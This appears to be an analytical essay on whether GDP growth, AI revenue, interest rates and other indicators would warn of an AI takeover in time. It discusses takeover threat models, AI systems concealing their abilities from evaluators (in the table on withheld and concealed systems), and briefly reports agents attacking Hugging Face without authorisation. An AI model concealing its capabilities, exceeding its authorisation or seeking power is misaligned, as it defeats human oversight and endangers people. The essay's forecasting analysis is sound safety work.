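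1/3 + (2/3 × 1/4) = 1/2.

This supports flat growth less than it seems to. Ten times today's world growth is about 30% a year, so in many of the cases in that half, growth would still far exceed Kokotajlo's 9%. And new goods can account for at most the second term, which is one chance in six.

The effect is also less likely to hold down growth worldwide than in a rich country. Average income worldwide is about a sixth of the American average, so billions of people still want more food, housing and medicine. If AI raised everybody to the American average within 20 years, world growth would average more than 9% a year.

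### Nvidia's missing income

Trade statistics already hide part of AI's contribution to GDP. Statisticians calculate GDP as domestic spending plus exports minus imports. Epoch AI's *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (2026) illustrates the problem with a hypothetical chip designed by Nvidia, the largest American designer of AI chips. Nvidia pays a foreign manufacturer $10,000 to make the chip, then sells it for $40,000 to a foreign company that builds servers. An American data centre buys the chip, inside a server, for $50,000.

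| | What the accounts should show | What they show |
|---|---|---|
| Spending by the data centre | +$50,000 | +$50,000 |
| Exports (Nvidia's contribution) | +$30,000 | $0 |
| Imports | −$50,000 | −$50,000 |
| American output | +$30,000 | $0 |

Nvidia's $30,000 is missing from US GDP because customs records cover only goods that cross the American border, and Nvidia sold this chip while it was abroad. The income doesn't count as an export of intellectual property either, since nobody paid for the design separately. Taiwan, where much of the manufacturing takes place, correctly leaves Nvidia's share out of its GDP, so the income is missing from gross world product too.

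Nobody records these sales directly, so Epoch used Nvidia's operating income as a stand-in for the missing value. It took the company's worldwide figure, removed some one-off charges, and counted only the share that Nvidia books in the United States. By this estimate, official figures understated American growth over the previous year by about 0.3 percentage points. The latest quarter's official growth rate was 1.5%. Epoch doesn't know whether its method overstates or understates the gap. The Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles American GDP, told Epoch that customs documents don't cover such sales, which supports the explanation but not the exact size of the gap.

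Economists at the Federal Reserve calculated that AI investment added about 0.75 percentage points to American growth in late 2025, but only 0.14 points after they subtracted imports, according to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026). If Epoch's finding is right, some of the value they subtracted as imports was American output. Goldman Sachs had already estimated that AI had added $160 billion to "true GDP" since 2022, most of it missing from the official figures (Fortune, 2025). That is only about 0.5% of American output, spread over nearly three years.

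Epoch projects that the gap in growth will reach 1.78 percentage points by the end of 2028 if Nvidia's income keeps growing exponentially at its recent pace. In a $30 trillion economy, the missing income would have to rise by more than $500 billion in a year. Nvidia's entire American pre-tax income was about $120 billion in the year to January 2026, so the projection is better read as a warning about the trend than as a forecast. Measured growth is too low only while Nvidia's share of output is rising. If that share levelled off, measured GDP would still be too low, but its growth rate would be about right.

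Gross domestic income, which adds up incomes instead of spending, includes Nvidia's profits, so analysts can use it to partly check for the gap. But it has its own errors, partly because people hide income from the tax authorities. In early 2026 it was 0.9% lower than GDP, even though it included the income that GDP missed.

### The order of events

The gaps in the statistics are far too small to hide a large acceleration today. The United States makes up about a quarter of the world economy, so the 0.3 points missing from its recorded growth lower recorded world growth by less than 0.1 points. Even the gap projected for 2028 would lower world growth by less than half a point, a small fraction of the rise needed to reach Kokotajlo's threshold. There is also no sign yet that people have moved most of their spending to new goods that AI made possible. World growth looks ordinary in 2026 mainly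 because AI hasn't yet changed most of the economy.

The index could matter much more later. Suppose that in 2040 robots do most of the world's work, but recorded growth is only 4%. It would be wrong to conclude from this figure that AI had achieved little, or that the most capable AI had never left the laboratories. If a takeover then happened, it would come before GDP growth accelerated, but Christiano would still have been right that AI would transform the economy first. People would also have had plenty of warning from seeing robots do most of the work.

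Steady growth in real GDP doesn't prove that technology is improving exponentially. *Non-Exponential Growth Theory* (Horii, 2024) describes an economy in which a constant number of new goods appears each year. In that economy, real GDP can keep growing even if the quantity, quality and variety of goods don't grow exponentially.

For someone waiting for the growth figures, an index that responds late or not at all has the same effect as a longer growth delay, L_G. It makes a takeover more likely to come before growth visibly accelerates, but it doesn't make a takeover more likely overall or make it happen sooner.

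## AI revenue and other measures that move before GDP

GDP growth may accelerate too late to serve as a warning, so forecasters look for measures that would change sooner. In 2023 Christiano proposed tracking the revenue of general-purpose AI systems. He noted that most people in the debate about takeoff speed expect explosive growth eventually but disagree about how large AI's economic effect will be before then.

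On the slow-takeoff view, AI would earn tens of trillions of dollars a year in the years before explosive growth, and full automation would look like the next step in an existing trend. On the fast-takeoff view, AI's annual revenue would reach only some lower level before explosive growth. Christiano didn't know how much lower, so he gave each of the six tenfold steps between $10 million and $10 trillion a one-in-six chance of containing that level. The low end represents something like ten people in a basement, and the high end is just below the slow-takeoff figure.

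Once revenue reaches R dollars a year without explosive growth, it has used up a fraction

F = log₁₀(R / 10⁷) / 6

of the range. On the fast view, the chance of revenue getting that far was 1 − F, while on the slow view it was close to 1. The odds of a slow takeoff therefore rise by a factor of 1/(1 − F). At $100 billion a year, F is 2/3 and the factor is 3. Somebody who started with a 30% belief in fast takeoff had odds of 3 to 7, and dividing by three gives 1 to 7, or 12.5%.

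| AI revenue per year | Share of the range used up (F) | Factor in favour of slow takeoff | Belief in fast takeoff, starting from 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1/3 | 1.5 | 22% |
| $10 billion | 1/2 | 2 | 18% |
| $100 billion | 2/3 | 3 | 12.5% |
| $1 trillion | 5/6 | 6 | 7% |

The 30% must be a probability assigned before AI earned much, or the calculation counts the same revenue twice. It must also be the probability of a very abrupt takeoff. Christiano later gave a 40–50% chance to a fast takeoff, but most of that was for cases near the boundary of his four-year test. In those cases AI would already be producing tens of trillions of dollars a year when the one-year doubling began, so revenue of $100 billion is not evidence against them.

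Revenue also matters for the four-year test. In his reply to *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, Christiano said the size of AI revenue before transformative AI was probably the biggest question. He thought a slow takeoff was very likely if revenue reached tens of trillions, but if it reached only tens or hundreds of billions, the answer would depend heavily on how one valued speculative investment in AI.

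### What the companies earn

Anthropic's revenue was $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). That is an annual rate of about $68 billion. OpenAI ended November with annualised revenue of about $50 billion, according to unnamed people quoted in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). The two total about $118 billion a year, or roughly 0.12% of a world output of $100 trillion. The figures are unaudited and leave out Google and every other developer.

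Revenue figures also depend on definitions. OpenAI's annualised figure combines active subscriptions with a yearly projection of recent usage. *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (The Straits Times, 2026) puts its actual third-quarter revenue at $10 billion, equivalent to $40 billion a year, and adds that the two companies have calculated revenue differently. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* at the end of September that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was nearing $70 billion, but the later Straits Times report implies about $50 billion at that date.

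The combined total is between $108 billion and $138 billion, depending on which OpenAI figure one uses. The difference is small on a logarithmic scale, so it barely changes the result. The 30% belief in fast takeoff falls to 12.3% with the lowest total and 11.7% with the highest.

Christiano guessed in 2023 that AI would earn about $1 billion that year and was on track for $10 billion within two or three years. Actual revenue has been much higher. Anthropic's revenue alone rose from $41 million in 2023 to $4.59 billion in 2025, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026). If Christiano's guess for 2023 was right, total AI revenue has since grown almost fourfold a year.

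That pace counts against his side of the argument because it exceeds the additive model's boundary of about 3.3. The level of revenue is evidence against the most abrupt scenarios, but its growth rate, if it lasted, would suggest a fast takeoff by the four-year test.

The rapid growth in AI revenue may not last. Anthropic's revenue grew by about 47% in the third quarter, after more than 140% in the second, and OpenAI's annualised revenue was roughly flat in October and November. Use of OpenAI's products could still have grown, because the company has cut its prices aggressively. If a company's average price falls by 21%, as the average token price in Ramp's data did in October, customers have to buy 27% more to keep its revenue level.

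Christiano suggested that cost might be a more reliable measure than revenue, because revenue depends on whether the AI's developer and its user are separate firms. When an advertising company pays Anthropic to write its software, the payment counts as AI revenue. When Google does the same work with its own model, it records no AI revenue but still pays for the computers.

### Does fast takeoff predict low revenue?

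Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objected in the same discussion that Christiano had credited his opponents with a prediction they hadn't made. Byrnes expected a fast takeoff, but from a kind of AI that didn't exist yet. He mostly expected large language models, the systems that earn the money, to level off while they were still assisting skilled people rather than replacing them, so his belief in fast takeoff gave him no basis for predicting how much those models would earn before then. He compared his belief to the law of conservation of energy, which can't be used to predict the half-life of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, and which physicists have no reason to doubt when they learn the half-life.

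Christiano answered that the belief does rule something out. If existing kinds of AI transformed the world first, that would itself be a slow takeoff, and the later invention would matter much less to anyone trying to reduce the risk. So a believer in fast takeoff has to expect today's kind of AI to level off below about $10 trillion. Perhaps they are only unsure where between $1 trillion and $10 trillion that will happen, but Christiano asked what would make $1 trillion possible and $10 trillion impossible.

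Byrnes suggested that AI might become about as important as the internet or the car, but no more important than that. He also thought the bottom of Christiano's range was far too low. He argued that it would have been unreasonable to expect all AI short of the dangerous kind to stay below $1 billion, because the translation industry was supposedly worth $60 billion a year and tourists were already using bad machine translation in the 1990s.

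The update depends a good deal on this choice of range:

| Where the ceiling might be | Factor in favour of slow takeoff at $100 billion | Belief in fast takeoff, starting from 30% |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million to $10 trillion | 3 | 12.5% |
| $10 million to $100 trillion | 2.3 | 15.5% |
| $1 billion to $10 trillion | 2 | 18% |
| $1 trillion to $10 trillion | 1 | 30% |

Christiano was willing to raise the top of the range to $100 trillion, which changes little, but moving the bottom to $1 trillion removes the update.

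Another participant defended Yudkowsky similarly, saying that he divides thinking into a weak kind, which can be profitable but never becomes fully general, and a strong kind, which can become fully general. On this account, AI revenue shows that the weak kind is worth more than he expected, but not that the division is false. Dividing the odds of fast takeoff by three or four also makes little difference to someone who was nearly certain of it. Dividing them by three lowers a 95% belief to 86%.

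Christiano replied that ten factors of two in the odds separate 99.9% from 50%, so nobody can keep ignoring a couple of them every few years. He also wanted a list of tasks that the weak kind of thinking could never do. Without one, revenue could rise for years and every new product could be classed as weak thinking after the fact. This second argument seems better, though it shows that the division needs a clearer definition, not that the division doesn't exist. Revenue of $118 billion should change the view of someone who thought AI would earn almost nothing until the end. It should barely change Byrnes's view, because his comparison with the internet allows for far more.

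### Fast growth that runs out of time

Revenue could also stay low because little time was left. One participant restated Christiano's argument as a claim about dates, in which Yudkowsky loses some credibility because he thought AI able to do everything might have arrived by now, and it hasn't. But the same evidence would favour people who think such AI is impossible. Christiano roughly accepted the restatement but insisted that one could equally say Yudkowsky expected weak AI to have little impact.

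He also admitted that, until takeoff happens, the test can only move belief towards slow takeoff. If Alice thinks the world will end at midnight and Bob thinks it will end at some random moment before midnight, each hour that passes without the end is evidence against Bob's view, even though he could still be right at 11 p.m.

If timelines are short, AI revenue could grow very fast and a takeover could still come before GDP growth accelerates. Suppose revenue starts at $118 billion and quadruples each year. It would pass $1 trillion after about 18 months and $10 trillion after a little over three years. If AI became able to seize power after one year, revenue would then be about $470 billion, still under half a per cent of world output.

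In the additive model, the first year of 9% growth begins when AI produces between 1.5% and 3% as much as people do, or roughly $1.5–3 trillion. AI revenue would reach that range in about two years if it quadrupled each year, and would reach the top of the range in nearly five if it only doubled. Customers may get much more from AI than they pay for it, so growth could accelerate at a lower revenue. Still, the revenue figures are probably most useful for roughly estimating how far away a growth acceleration is, which a forecaster can compare with a separate estimate of when AI will become dangerous.

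### Investment and share prices

Companies must pay for computers before they can sell what the computers do, so investment should rise before revenue. Anthropic has committed to spend $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure, with $70 billion due within 12 months, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). OpenAI has committed to spend around $750 billion by the end of the decade.

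These commitments are hard to keep secret, and they would reveal a build-up even if the developer never sold its best model. But a data centre looks the same from outside whether it is used to answer customers' questions or to design the next AI system. Investment would also give little warning of a software intelligence explosion, which by definition needs hardly any new chips.

Share prices respond even faster. Investors valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion in late October, down from roughly $2 trillion a week earlier, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026). The company had just disclosed some of its finances to investors, and AI shares were falling worldwide. Its models' capabilities had not changed comparably. After the company went public, its shares fell below their listing price and then rose to 45% above it.

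A share is a claim on a company's profits, so its price depends on competition, taxes and borrowing costs as well as on AI capability. Cheap, widely available AI could transform the economy while the companies that make it earn very little. Investors who expected an AI takeover would have no reason to pay more for shares, because they might never receive the profits.

### Interest rates

The economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue that long-term interest rates should rise if people expect either rapid growth or catastrophe. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now, and people who expect to be dead by then have no reason to, so both groups will lend only at a high rate.

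A simplified version of the standard formula is

r = ρ + γg + h.

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, g is the expected growth of consumption per person, γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value to them, and h is the yearly chance that everyone dies. With ρ at 1%, γ at 1, g at 2% and no risk of extinction, the rate is 3%. It would rise to 10% if everyone became sure of 9% growth, or if growth stayed at 2% and everyone came to expect a 7% chance of extinction each year.

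A high rate would therefore be a warning, but it wouldn't show which outcome investors expected. A moderate chance of either outcome is also harder to detect than these examples suggest. Suppose investors think there is a 10% chance that a ten-year bond will be nearly worthless to them when it pays out, because they will be either dead or too rich to need the money. They will pay about 10% less for it, which adds only about 1.1 percentage points to its annual yield. A 30% chance adds 3.6 points, and a 50% chance adds 7.2.

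The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which tracks yields on inflation-protected US government bonds, found that ten-year real rates were high but not clearly outside their historical range. This is some evidence that investors as a group put the chance of explosive growth or extinction within ten years well below 50%. It is much weaker evidence against a 10% chance, because borrowing by governments and for new data centres could also move rates by a percentage point.

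Investors could be wrong. Someone who foresees an extinction that everyone else has missed can profit only by borrowing now and spending the money before it happens, and few people can borrow enough to move the bond market. Interest rates might also not rise before a takeover that leaves people alive with their savings intact. If bondholders expected an AI-advised faction to take over a government and keep paying its debts, they would have little reason to demand a higher yield.

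### Stanford's tracker

*The Takeoff Tracker*, from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, combines real interest rates with 11 other US indicators. It builds on a 2021 paper by the economist William Nordhaus, who proposed six tests for an approaching "economic singularity" and concluded that a singularity was not near. The lab kept three of his tests, including a rising share of income going to capital, and added other indicators such as electricity generation.

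For each indicator, the researchers fit a trend to data that usually run from 1997 to 2019. They simulate what could have happened afterwards if the indicator had stayed around its fitted 2010 level. A result in the top 20% of the simulations counts as mild evidence of takeoff, and one in the top 5% as strong evidence. In June 2026, two indicators gave strong evidence, three gave mild evidence, and seven, including growth in output and productivity, were neutral. The laboratory saw no decisive evidence of takeoff.

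If nothing had changed and the indicators were independent, an average of about 2.4 of the 12 would land in the top 20% by chance, and five or more would do so about 7% of the time. But they aren't independent, since several measure overlapping parts of the capital stock. Both of the strong results, the capital share of income and the share of software and research in business assets, continue rises that began long before modern AI. The method holds the older trend flat after 2010, so an indicator can score highly just by continuing its earlier trend.

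The tracker deliberately focuses on direct economic effects, so it is better at confirming an acceleration than at warning early of a takeover. But one of its indicators is relevant to takeover risk. The researchers estimate how much of each dollar spent on electronics ultimately pays for machines and other private capital rather than workers, across the whole supply chain. If that share reached 100%, machines could produce more machines without any human labour. The share is flat or slightly falling, which is mildly reassuring about an AI that aims to do without people, but not about one that could keep people working under its control.

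### Withheld and concealed systems

Measures of AI's abilities can move before any sales or investment. METR measures the length of tasks a model can complete with a given reliability, based on how long they take humans. The ability to complete longer tasks matters for both running a business and carrying out a coup, so this measure tracks a shared cause of growth and takeover. It doesn't measure skill at persuasion or hacking specifically, and Naam's objection that benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to mark also applies.

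Research "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up AI research, is closer to the danger Kokotajlo has in mind. The AI Futures Project, his forecasting group, anchors its forecasts to both uplift and revenue. Uplift can rise inside one company while the rest of the economy hardly changes, as METR's visit to Anthropic suggested. But outsiders usually have to rely on the company's own account of it.

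Secrecy can affect these measures because a developer may withhold a system from the market, or the system itself may conceal what it can do.

| Measure | What it mainly tracks | If the developer withholds the system | If the system conceals its abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI revenue | Growth | Misses it | Counts only the abilities it sells |
| Computing costs and investment | Preparation for either | Shows the spending but not its purpose | The same |
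| Share prices | Expected profits | Mostly miss it, unless news leaks | Miss what investors don't know |
| Real interest rates | Expected growth or extinction | Miss it unless investors suspect it | Miss it unless investors suspect it |
| Takeoff Tracker | Growth and the replacement of workers | Mostly misses it | Counts only the work it openly does |
| Task length | Abilities useful for either | Catches it if evaluators get access | May be far too low |
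| Research uplift | Danger, and later growth | Catches it if the company reports honestly | May be too low, though faster research is hard to hide from the staff |

In the autumn of 2026, the danger from AI seems to have grown even as revenue growth slowed, so someone who followed only sales figures would have thought the danger was easing. Anthropic's sales growth slowed sharply in the third quarter. Yet Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September, and METR's November report pointed to faster research. Anthropic also warned in its share prospectus that using AI to speed up its own research might improve its models faster than it could develop safety measures for them.

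Comparing a company's costs with its revenue might help expose an AI system it is withholding. If its computing bill rose much faster than its sales, it might be keeping more of its best AI for itself, although it might also be losing money on its customers. Anthropic's accounts show the opposite pattern. In the first nine months of 2026, its computing and infrastructure costs were 329% higher than a year earlier, while its revenue was about 1,200% higher. But this comparison could miss a system like Kokotajlo's hypothetical political adviser. At $1 million a day, the adviser would have added about 1.5% to those costs, which came to roughly $19 billion.

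## Questions for which growth remains the right measure

Research uplift and task length may give earlier warning of dangerous AI than GDP does, but governments can't use them to forecast tax revenue. *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (AI Frontiers, 2026) points out that budgets, pensions and tax codes all depend on growth forecasts. Suppose a government owes 100% of GDP and lets its debt grow by 8% a year in real terms because it expects AI to raise growth to 9%. If growth does reach 9%, the debt falls to 91% of GDP after ten years. If growth stays at 3%, it rises to 161%. To judge which forecast to believe, the government would need to know how soon firms will use the best AI as well as how good it is.

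### The case for a growth criterion

In February 2025 Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, dismissed companies' claims to have reached artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "nonsensical benchmark hacking", according to TechRadar's *Satya Nadella says AI is yet to have its Excel moment*. AGI means AI that matches people at most kinds of thinking. Nadella looked to economic growth instead, and said that if AI was like the Industrial Revolution, he wanted to see developed economies grow by about 5% a year after inflation.

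The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a more careful argument in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025). People define AGI by how a system works inside, by its test scores, or by its effect on the world. Researchers can't yet see inside a system well enough to say whether it understands anything, and developers can train for a test without making the system more useful. Narayanan and Kapoor care most about effects, and they consider a qualitative change in GDP growth a good proxy for any fundamental change in the economy.

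Growth also works as a measure whether automation comes from language models or from a design nobody has invented yet. AI companies don't compile GDP figures and can't raise them by choosing an easier test. GDP is less sensitive to survey wording than the Census Bureau's figures on AI adoption are.

Definitions based on the share of tasks AI can do have a different weakness, because the share depends on which year's tasks one counts. Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal (2024), in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, note that machines have probably already taken over more than 80% of the tasks people did in 1800. People moved on to other work as machines did so.

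According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), the same three economists define transformative AI as AI that raises total factor productivity growth to at least three to five times its historical rate. Total factor productivity is the part of output that more workers and more equipment don't explain. New equipment can raise output per worker without a lasting gain in efficiency, according to a RAND paper, so measuring total factor productivity helps to separate better technology from a building boom. The threshold is much lower than Cotra's tenfold acceleration, so the economy might cross it years earlier.

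Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, use a stricter threshold that requires world output to exceed 130% of its highest level in any previous year. If output fell from 100 to 70 in a war and returned to 100 a year later, that 43% growth wouldn't count. They thought the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century were about even.

They also defend the statistics by pointing out that, in rich countries, early estimates of GDP don't differ systematically from later, more thorough ones. But both sets of estimates could contain the same error, such as Nvidia's missing income.

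A precise growth threshold lets forecasters see where they disagree, whereas two people who disagree about "AGI by 2040" may have different systems in mind. For example, Potlogea and Ho think it is overconfident to put the chance of growth above 30% a year this century below 1% or above 99%.

But the choice of threshold matters a great deal. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that growth during the Industrial Revolution averaged less than 3% a year and was remarkable because it lasted for decades. The Industrial Revolution would not have met Kokotajlo's 9% threshold or Nadella's 5%.

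### Capability takeoff and impact takeoff

Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) distinguishes how fast AI improves from how fast it changes the world. Capability takeoff is the improvement in AI's abilities as they approach and pass human abilities. Impact takeoff is the transition from AI having a significant effect on the world to having a transformative one. For the economy, Davidson counts an extra $5 trillion of world output a year as significant and a roughly tenfold rise in growth as transformative.

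The impact takeoff can be faster or slower than the capability takeoff. Suppose AI becomes able to do a fifth of cognitive tasks in 2030, but firms take six years to put it to use. In 2036 AI becomes able to do all of them, and because it can help with its own adoption, firms need only one more year. The capability takeoff lasts six years and the impact takeoff lasts one, from 2036 to 2037. If regulators instead allowed the 2036 AI into most workplaces only gradually, the impact takeoff could last for decades.

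Davidson thinks impact takeoff is probably the more important of the two, though harder to forecast. He measures it with GDP because GDP tends to rise with military power, technology and the world's total capacity to produce things. One of his measures is the time growth takes to rise from 5% to 20% a year, excluding recoveries from wars and disasters. World growth last exceeded 5% in 2006, so he treats that rate as a sign that something unusual is happening.

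He agrees with Kokotajlo that signs in the economy may appear only long after AI has become dangerous. Growth can also be a poor guide to AI's capabilities afterwards. In his model, even unlimited AI thinking raises GDP only about fourfold until technology improves or people build more physical capital.

### Output if everyone used the AI

Cotra's definition of transformative AI assumes that people use the software wherever it would be profitable, so the definition removes the growth delay, L_G, from Kokotajlo's inequality. In the earlier numerical example, transformative AI would arrive in year 0, two and a half years before the takeover, although growth would not accelerate until year 4.

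Cotra's definition doesn't address Kokotajlo's point that seizing power and accelerating growth may need different skills. An AI that was superb at hacking and persuasion but poor at everything else might be able to seize power. But it wouldn't be transformative under the definition, because it couldn't make the economy grow ten times as fast, however widely it was used.

With this condition, a growth criterion also loses its main advantage, that anyone can look up the answer, because nobody can observe what output would be if everybody used the software. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that until AI has spread everywhere, people won't even know whether it could do the work in principle, because no test can reproduce every complication of real workplaces.

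Trials in a few firms would help but couldn't settle the matter. If they showed that AI could do tasks making up 30% of costs for almost nothing, and that the whole economy could adopt it within five years, the earlier formula for weak links implies that output would rise by 13% with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 and by 192% with an elasticity of 0.75. Including ordinary growth of 3%, the economy would grow by about 5.5% a year in the first case and 28% in the second. Economists who agreed about every trial but assumed different elasticities could therefore disagree about whether the AI was transformative.

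Davidson's own measure of capability is easier to test. He says AI can "readily" perform a task if the necessary changes to a firm's workflow would be profitable and would take less than a year if the firm made them a priority. A few willing firms could check this for a particular task, but they would still have to estimate how far the result applied to other firms.

### Forecasts that leave out takeover

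People who forecast when growth will pass a threshold usually assume that no catastrophe happens first. Statisticians would call such a catastrophe a competing risk, because it could prevent the event being forecast. In a study of how long hip replacements last, for example, some patients die before their new hip can wear out.

Suppose growth has a constant yearly hazard a of passing the threshold, and takeover has a constant yearly hazard b. A hazard is the rate at which an event happens, given that it hasn't happened yet. If a takeover ends the growth record, the chance that growth passes the threshold first, within t years, is

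P(growth first) = a / (a + b) × (1 − e^(−(a + b)t)).

With illustrative annual hazards of 5% for growth acceleration and 3% for AI takeover, there is about a 34% chance that growth accelerates first within ten years, a 21% chance that takeover comes first, and a 45% chance that neither happens. A forecaster who ignored takeover would give growth acceleration a 39% chance.

The five-point difference looks small, but the forecaster has also left out the 21%. If the takeover hazard stayed at 3% even after growth accelerated, the total chance of a takeover within ten years would be about 26%. A takeover in that decade would therefore have about a four-in-five chance of coming before the growth threshold.

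The wording of the question can matter even more. In *Don’t Condition on no Catastrophes*, Scott Garrabrant, an AI alignment researcher, complains that people ask when AGI will arrive "conditioned on" no collapse happening first. He thinks most of them really want to know when it would arrive if collapse were impossible. With the same hazards, the two questions have very different answers:

| Question about the growth threshold | Chance within ten years | Time until the chance reaches 50% |
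|---|---|---|
| When would growth pass it if takeover were impossible? | 39% | 13.9 years |
| When will growth pass it before any takeover? | 34% | 20.1 years |
| If growth does pass it before any takeover, when? | 55% | 8.7 years |

The last answer is the earliest because a takeover is more likely to happen during a long wait for growth to accelerate than during a short one. The cases in which growth accelerates first are therefore mostly those in which it accelerates soon.

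Ignoring takeover is reasonable for some purposes. A pension fund can't do much to prepare for a world in which its members are dead or powerless, so it should plan for the other futures. The chance of faster growth in those futures is 39% if the hazards are independent. That figure would badly mislead somebody deciding how much to spend on preventing a takeover.

In reality, the hazards aren't independent, because both depend on how fast AI improves. Suppose there is an even chance that AI progress stalls, making both hazards zero, or continues, making them 10% for growth and 6% for takeover. The average hazards are the same as before, but the chance of growth coming first within ten years is 25%, or 32% if one ignores takeover. Ignoring takeover therefore causes a larger error than it does when the hazards are independent.

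Growth could also be slower in some of the most dangerous futures. Erdil and Besiroglu note that firms may not deploy AI widely if they can't rely on it to do what they want. They suggest a case where people have to keep 25% of tasks and the elasticity of substitution is about 1/3. Automating everything else would then raise output at most eightfold. Over ten years, that would be growth of about 27% a year, just short of their threshold. They think alignment problems are unlikely to prevent explosive growth, but a world struggling to control its AI might look less transformed than one that had succeeded.

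Published growth models often assume away the competing risk. *On Not Feeling the AGI*, another thezvi post, makes this criticism of GATE, the model that Potlogea and Ho used. GATE also excludes a software intelligence explosion during ordinary growth, because its software can improve that fast only if the economy grows at absurd rates, such as more than 1,000% a year. Its results therefore aren't evidence against Kokotajlo's order of events.

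Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, explicitly assumes that AI agents are safe. The report compares a world where AI only assists people with one where AI agents can replace them. On average, the economy with agents grows 3.8 percentage points a year faster until 2045. By then it is about 3.6 times as large as the economy without them, although the report elsewhere gives three times or nearly four. A steady advantage of 3.8 points would make it only about twice as large, so a few simulations with enormous growth must account for much of the average. Sytsma presents the results as an upper bound on the economic benefits, and a government would have to weigh them against a separate estimate of the danger.

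### Matching the measure to the question

In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan assigns a different measure to each stage in the spread of AI. Benchmarks measure new methods, "uplift" studies measure how much products help their users, surveys measure early adoption, and economic indicators measure how far society has adapted. A similar division works for the questions that people try to answer with growth figures:

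| Question | Best measures | Usefulness of GDP growth |
|---|---|---|
| When must safety work be finished? | Tests of dangerous skills, research uplift, signs of misbehaviour | Low, because it may accelerate too late |
| When must labour policy change? | Wages and employment by occupation, labour's share of income | Moderate, because it shows how much income there is to share |
| Can the government pay its debts and pensions? | Growth forecasts, tax revenue by source | High |
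| Has AI transformed living standards? | Real income and consumption of typical households, health, leisure | High, but incomplete |
| Is a sceptic of AI's economic impact right? | Growth in GDP and productivity over an agreed period | High for large effects, low for small ones |

Even a perfect forecast of the average date would be the wrong target for safety work. With a takeover hazard of 3% a year, the chance of a takeover reaches 5% after 21 months and 50% after 23 years. Someone who planned to finish safety work by the median date for faster growth, about 14 years away, would have a 34% chance of being too late. Kokotajlo's five conditions for a slow takeoff are also more relevant to safety work than growth is.

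Labour policy may have to change while growth still looks healthy. In a macroeconomic model from Anthropic, AI raises productivity but lowers the demand for office workers, and unemployment can stay high because a software engineer can't easily become an electrician. If GDP rose by 50% while labour's share of it fell from 60% to 40%, total pay would not rise, and a government that looked only at GDP would miss the problem.

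Tax revenue also depends on the source of growth. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek's *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”* describes work by Pascual Restrepo in which labour's share of income eventually approaches zero, so a tax on wages would raise almost nothing. Suppose a government taxes wages at 30% and other income at 15%. If labour's share fell from 60% to 10%, revenue would fall from 24% of GDP to 16.5%, and GDP would have to rise by 45% to keep revenue constant.

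Living standards are closer to what GDP was designed to track, but Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal treat output as only one sign of welfare, which also depends on health, happiness and a sense of purpose. Trammell's argument about new goods is another reason not to rely on real GDP alone.

Growth is the most direct test of a sceptical forecast such as that of the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to raise American productivity by 0.71% over ten years, or about 0.07% a year. Korinek's scenarios include growth of up to 18% a year, roughly 250 times as much. AI Frontiers puts the difference at 25-fold because it compares Acemoglu's ten-year total with Korinek's yearly rate. A few years of 10% growth would refute Acemoglu's forecast. Ordinary growth wouldn't prove it right, because 0.07 percentage points a year is far too small to see in the national figures, and a large effect might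 still be on its way.

Researchers could test the reasons for Acemoglu's view earlier with more detailed data. He thinks AI will struggle with tasks where success is hard to judge, such as diagnosing a patient or teaching a class. AI Frontiers suggests comparing wages across occupations. If copywriters' pay falls while nurses' and teachers' pay does not, that supports Acemoglu's view. If AI also moves into the harder jobs, that supports Korinek's.

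### Why a good definition can still mislead

*Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of “slow takeoff”*, a short LessWrong essay, gives the critics' reply that the world could have very powerful AI for years without extreme growth if regulation keeps AI out of housing and medicine. Defining slow takeoff by growth leaves that period without a name, although it could be very important for safety. The essay argues that rules against using AI to build houses probably wouldn't stop researchers from using it to make other AI safer.

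The essay also uses the example of computers replacing typists, which would have shown up in typists' employment and wages but very little in GDP. In Import AI's *AI oversight is difficult* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark similarly warns that if people can't measure the AI sector's growth, the sector may surprise them in ways that are hard to recover from.

Narayanan and Kapoor offer the best reason to think that the spread of AI through the economy also matters for risk. They distinguish an AI's capability from its power, which depends on what people allow it to do. If AI can become dangerous only once people give it authority, adoption figures would help to measure the danger. But people don't always decide how much power an AI has. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face although nobody had authorised them to attack it. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that they could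 be wrong about AI rapidly improving itself and recommend early-warning systems for it, but they don't suggest using GDP for that purpose.

A forecaster could reduce the confusion by counting either a growth acceleration or a takeover as a transformation. In the worked example, the chance of a transformation within ten years would then be 55%, compared with 34% for growth coming first. But a single date for both events would be useless to a finance minister, who needs to know when tax revenue will rise. It would also be of limited use to a safety researcher, who needs to know when AI could take over. Both would still need separate forecasts.
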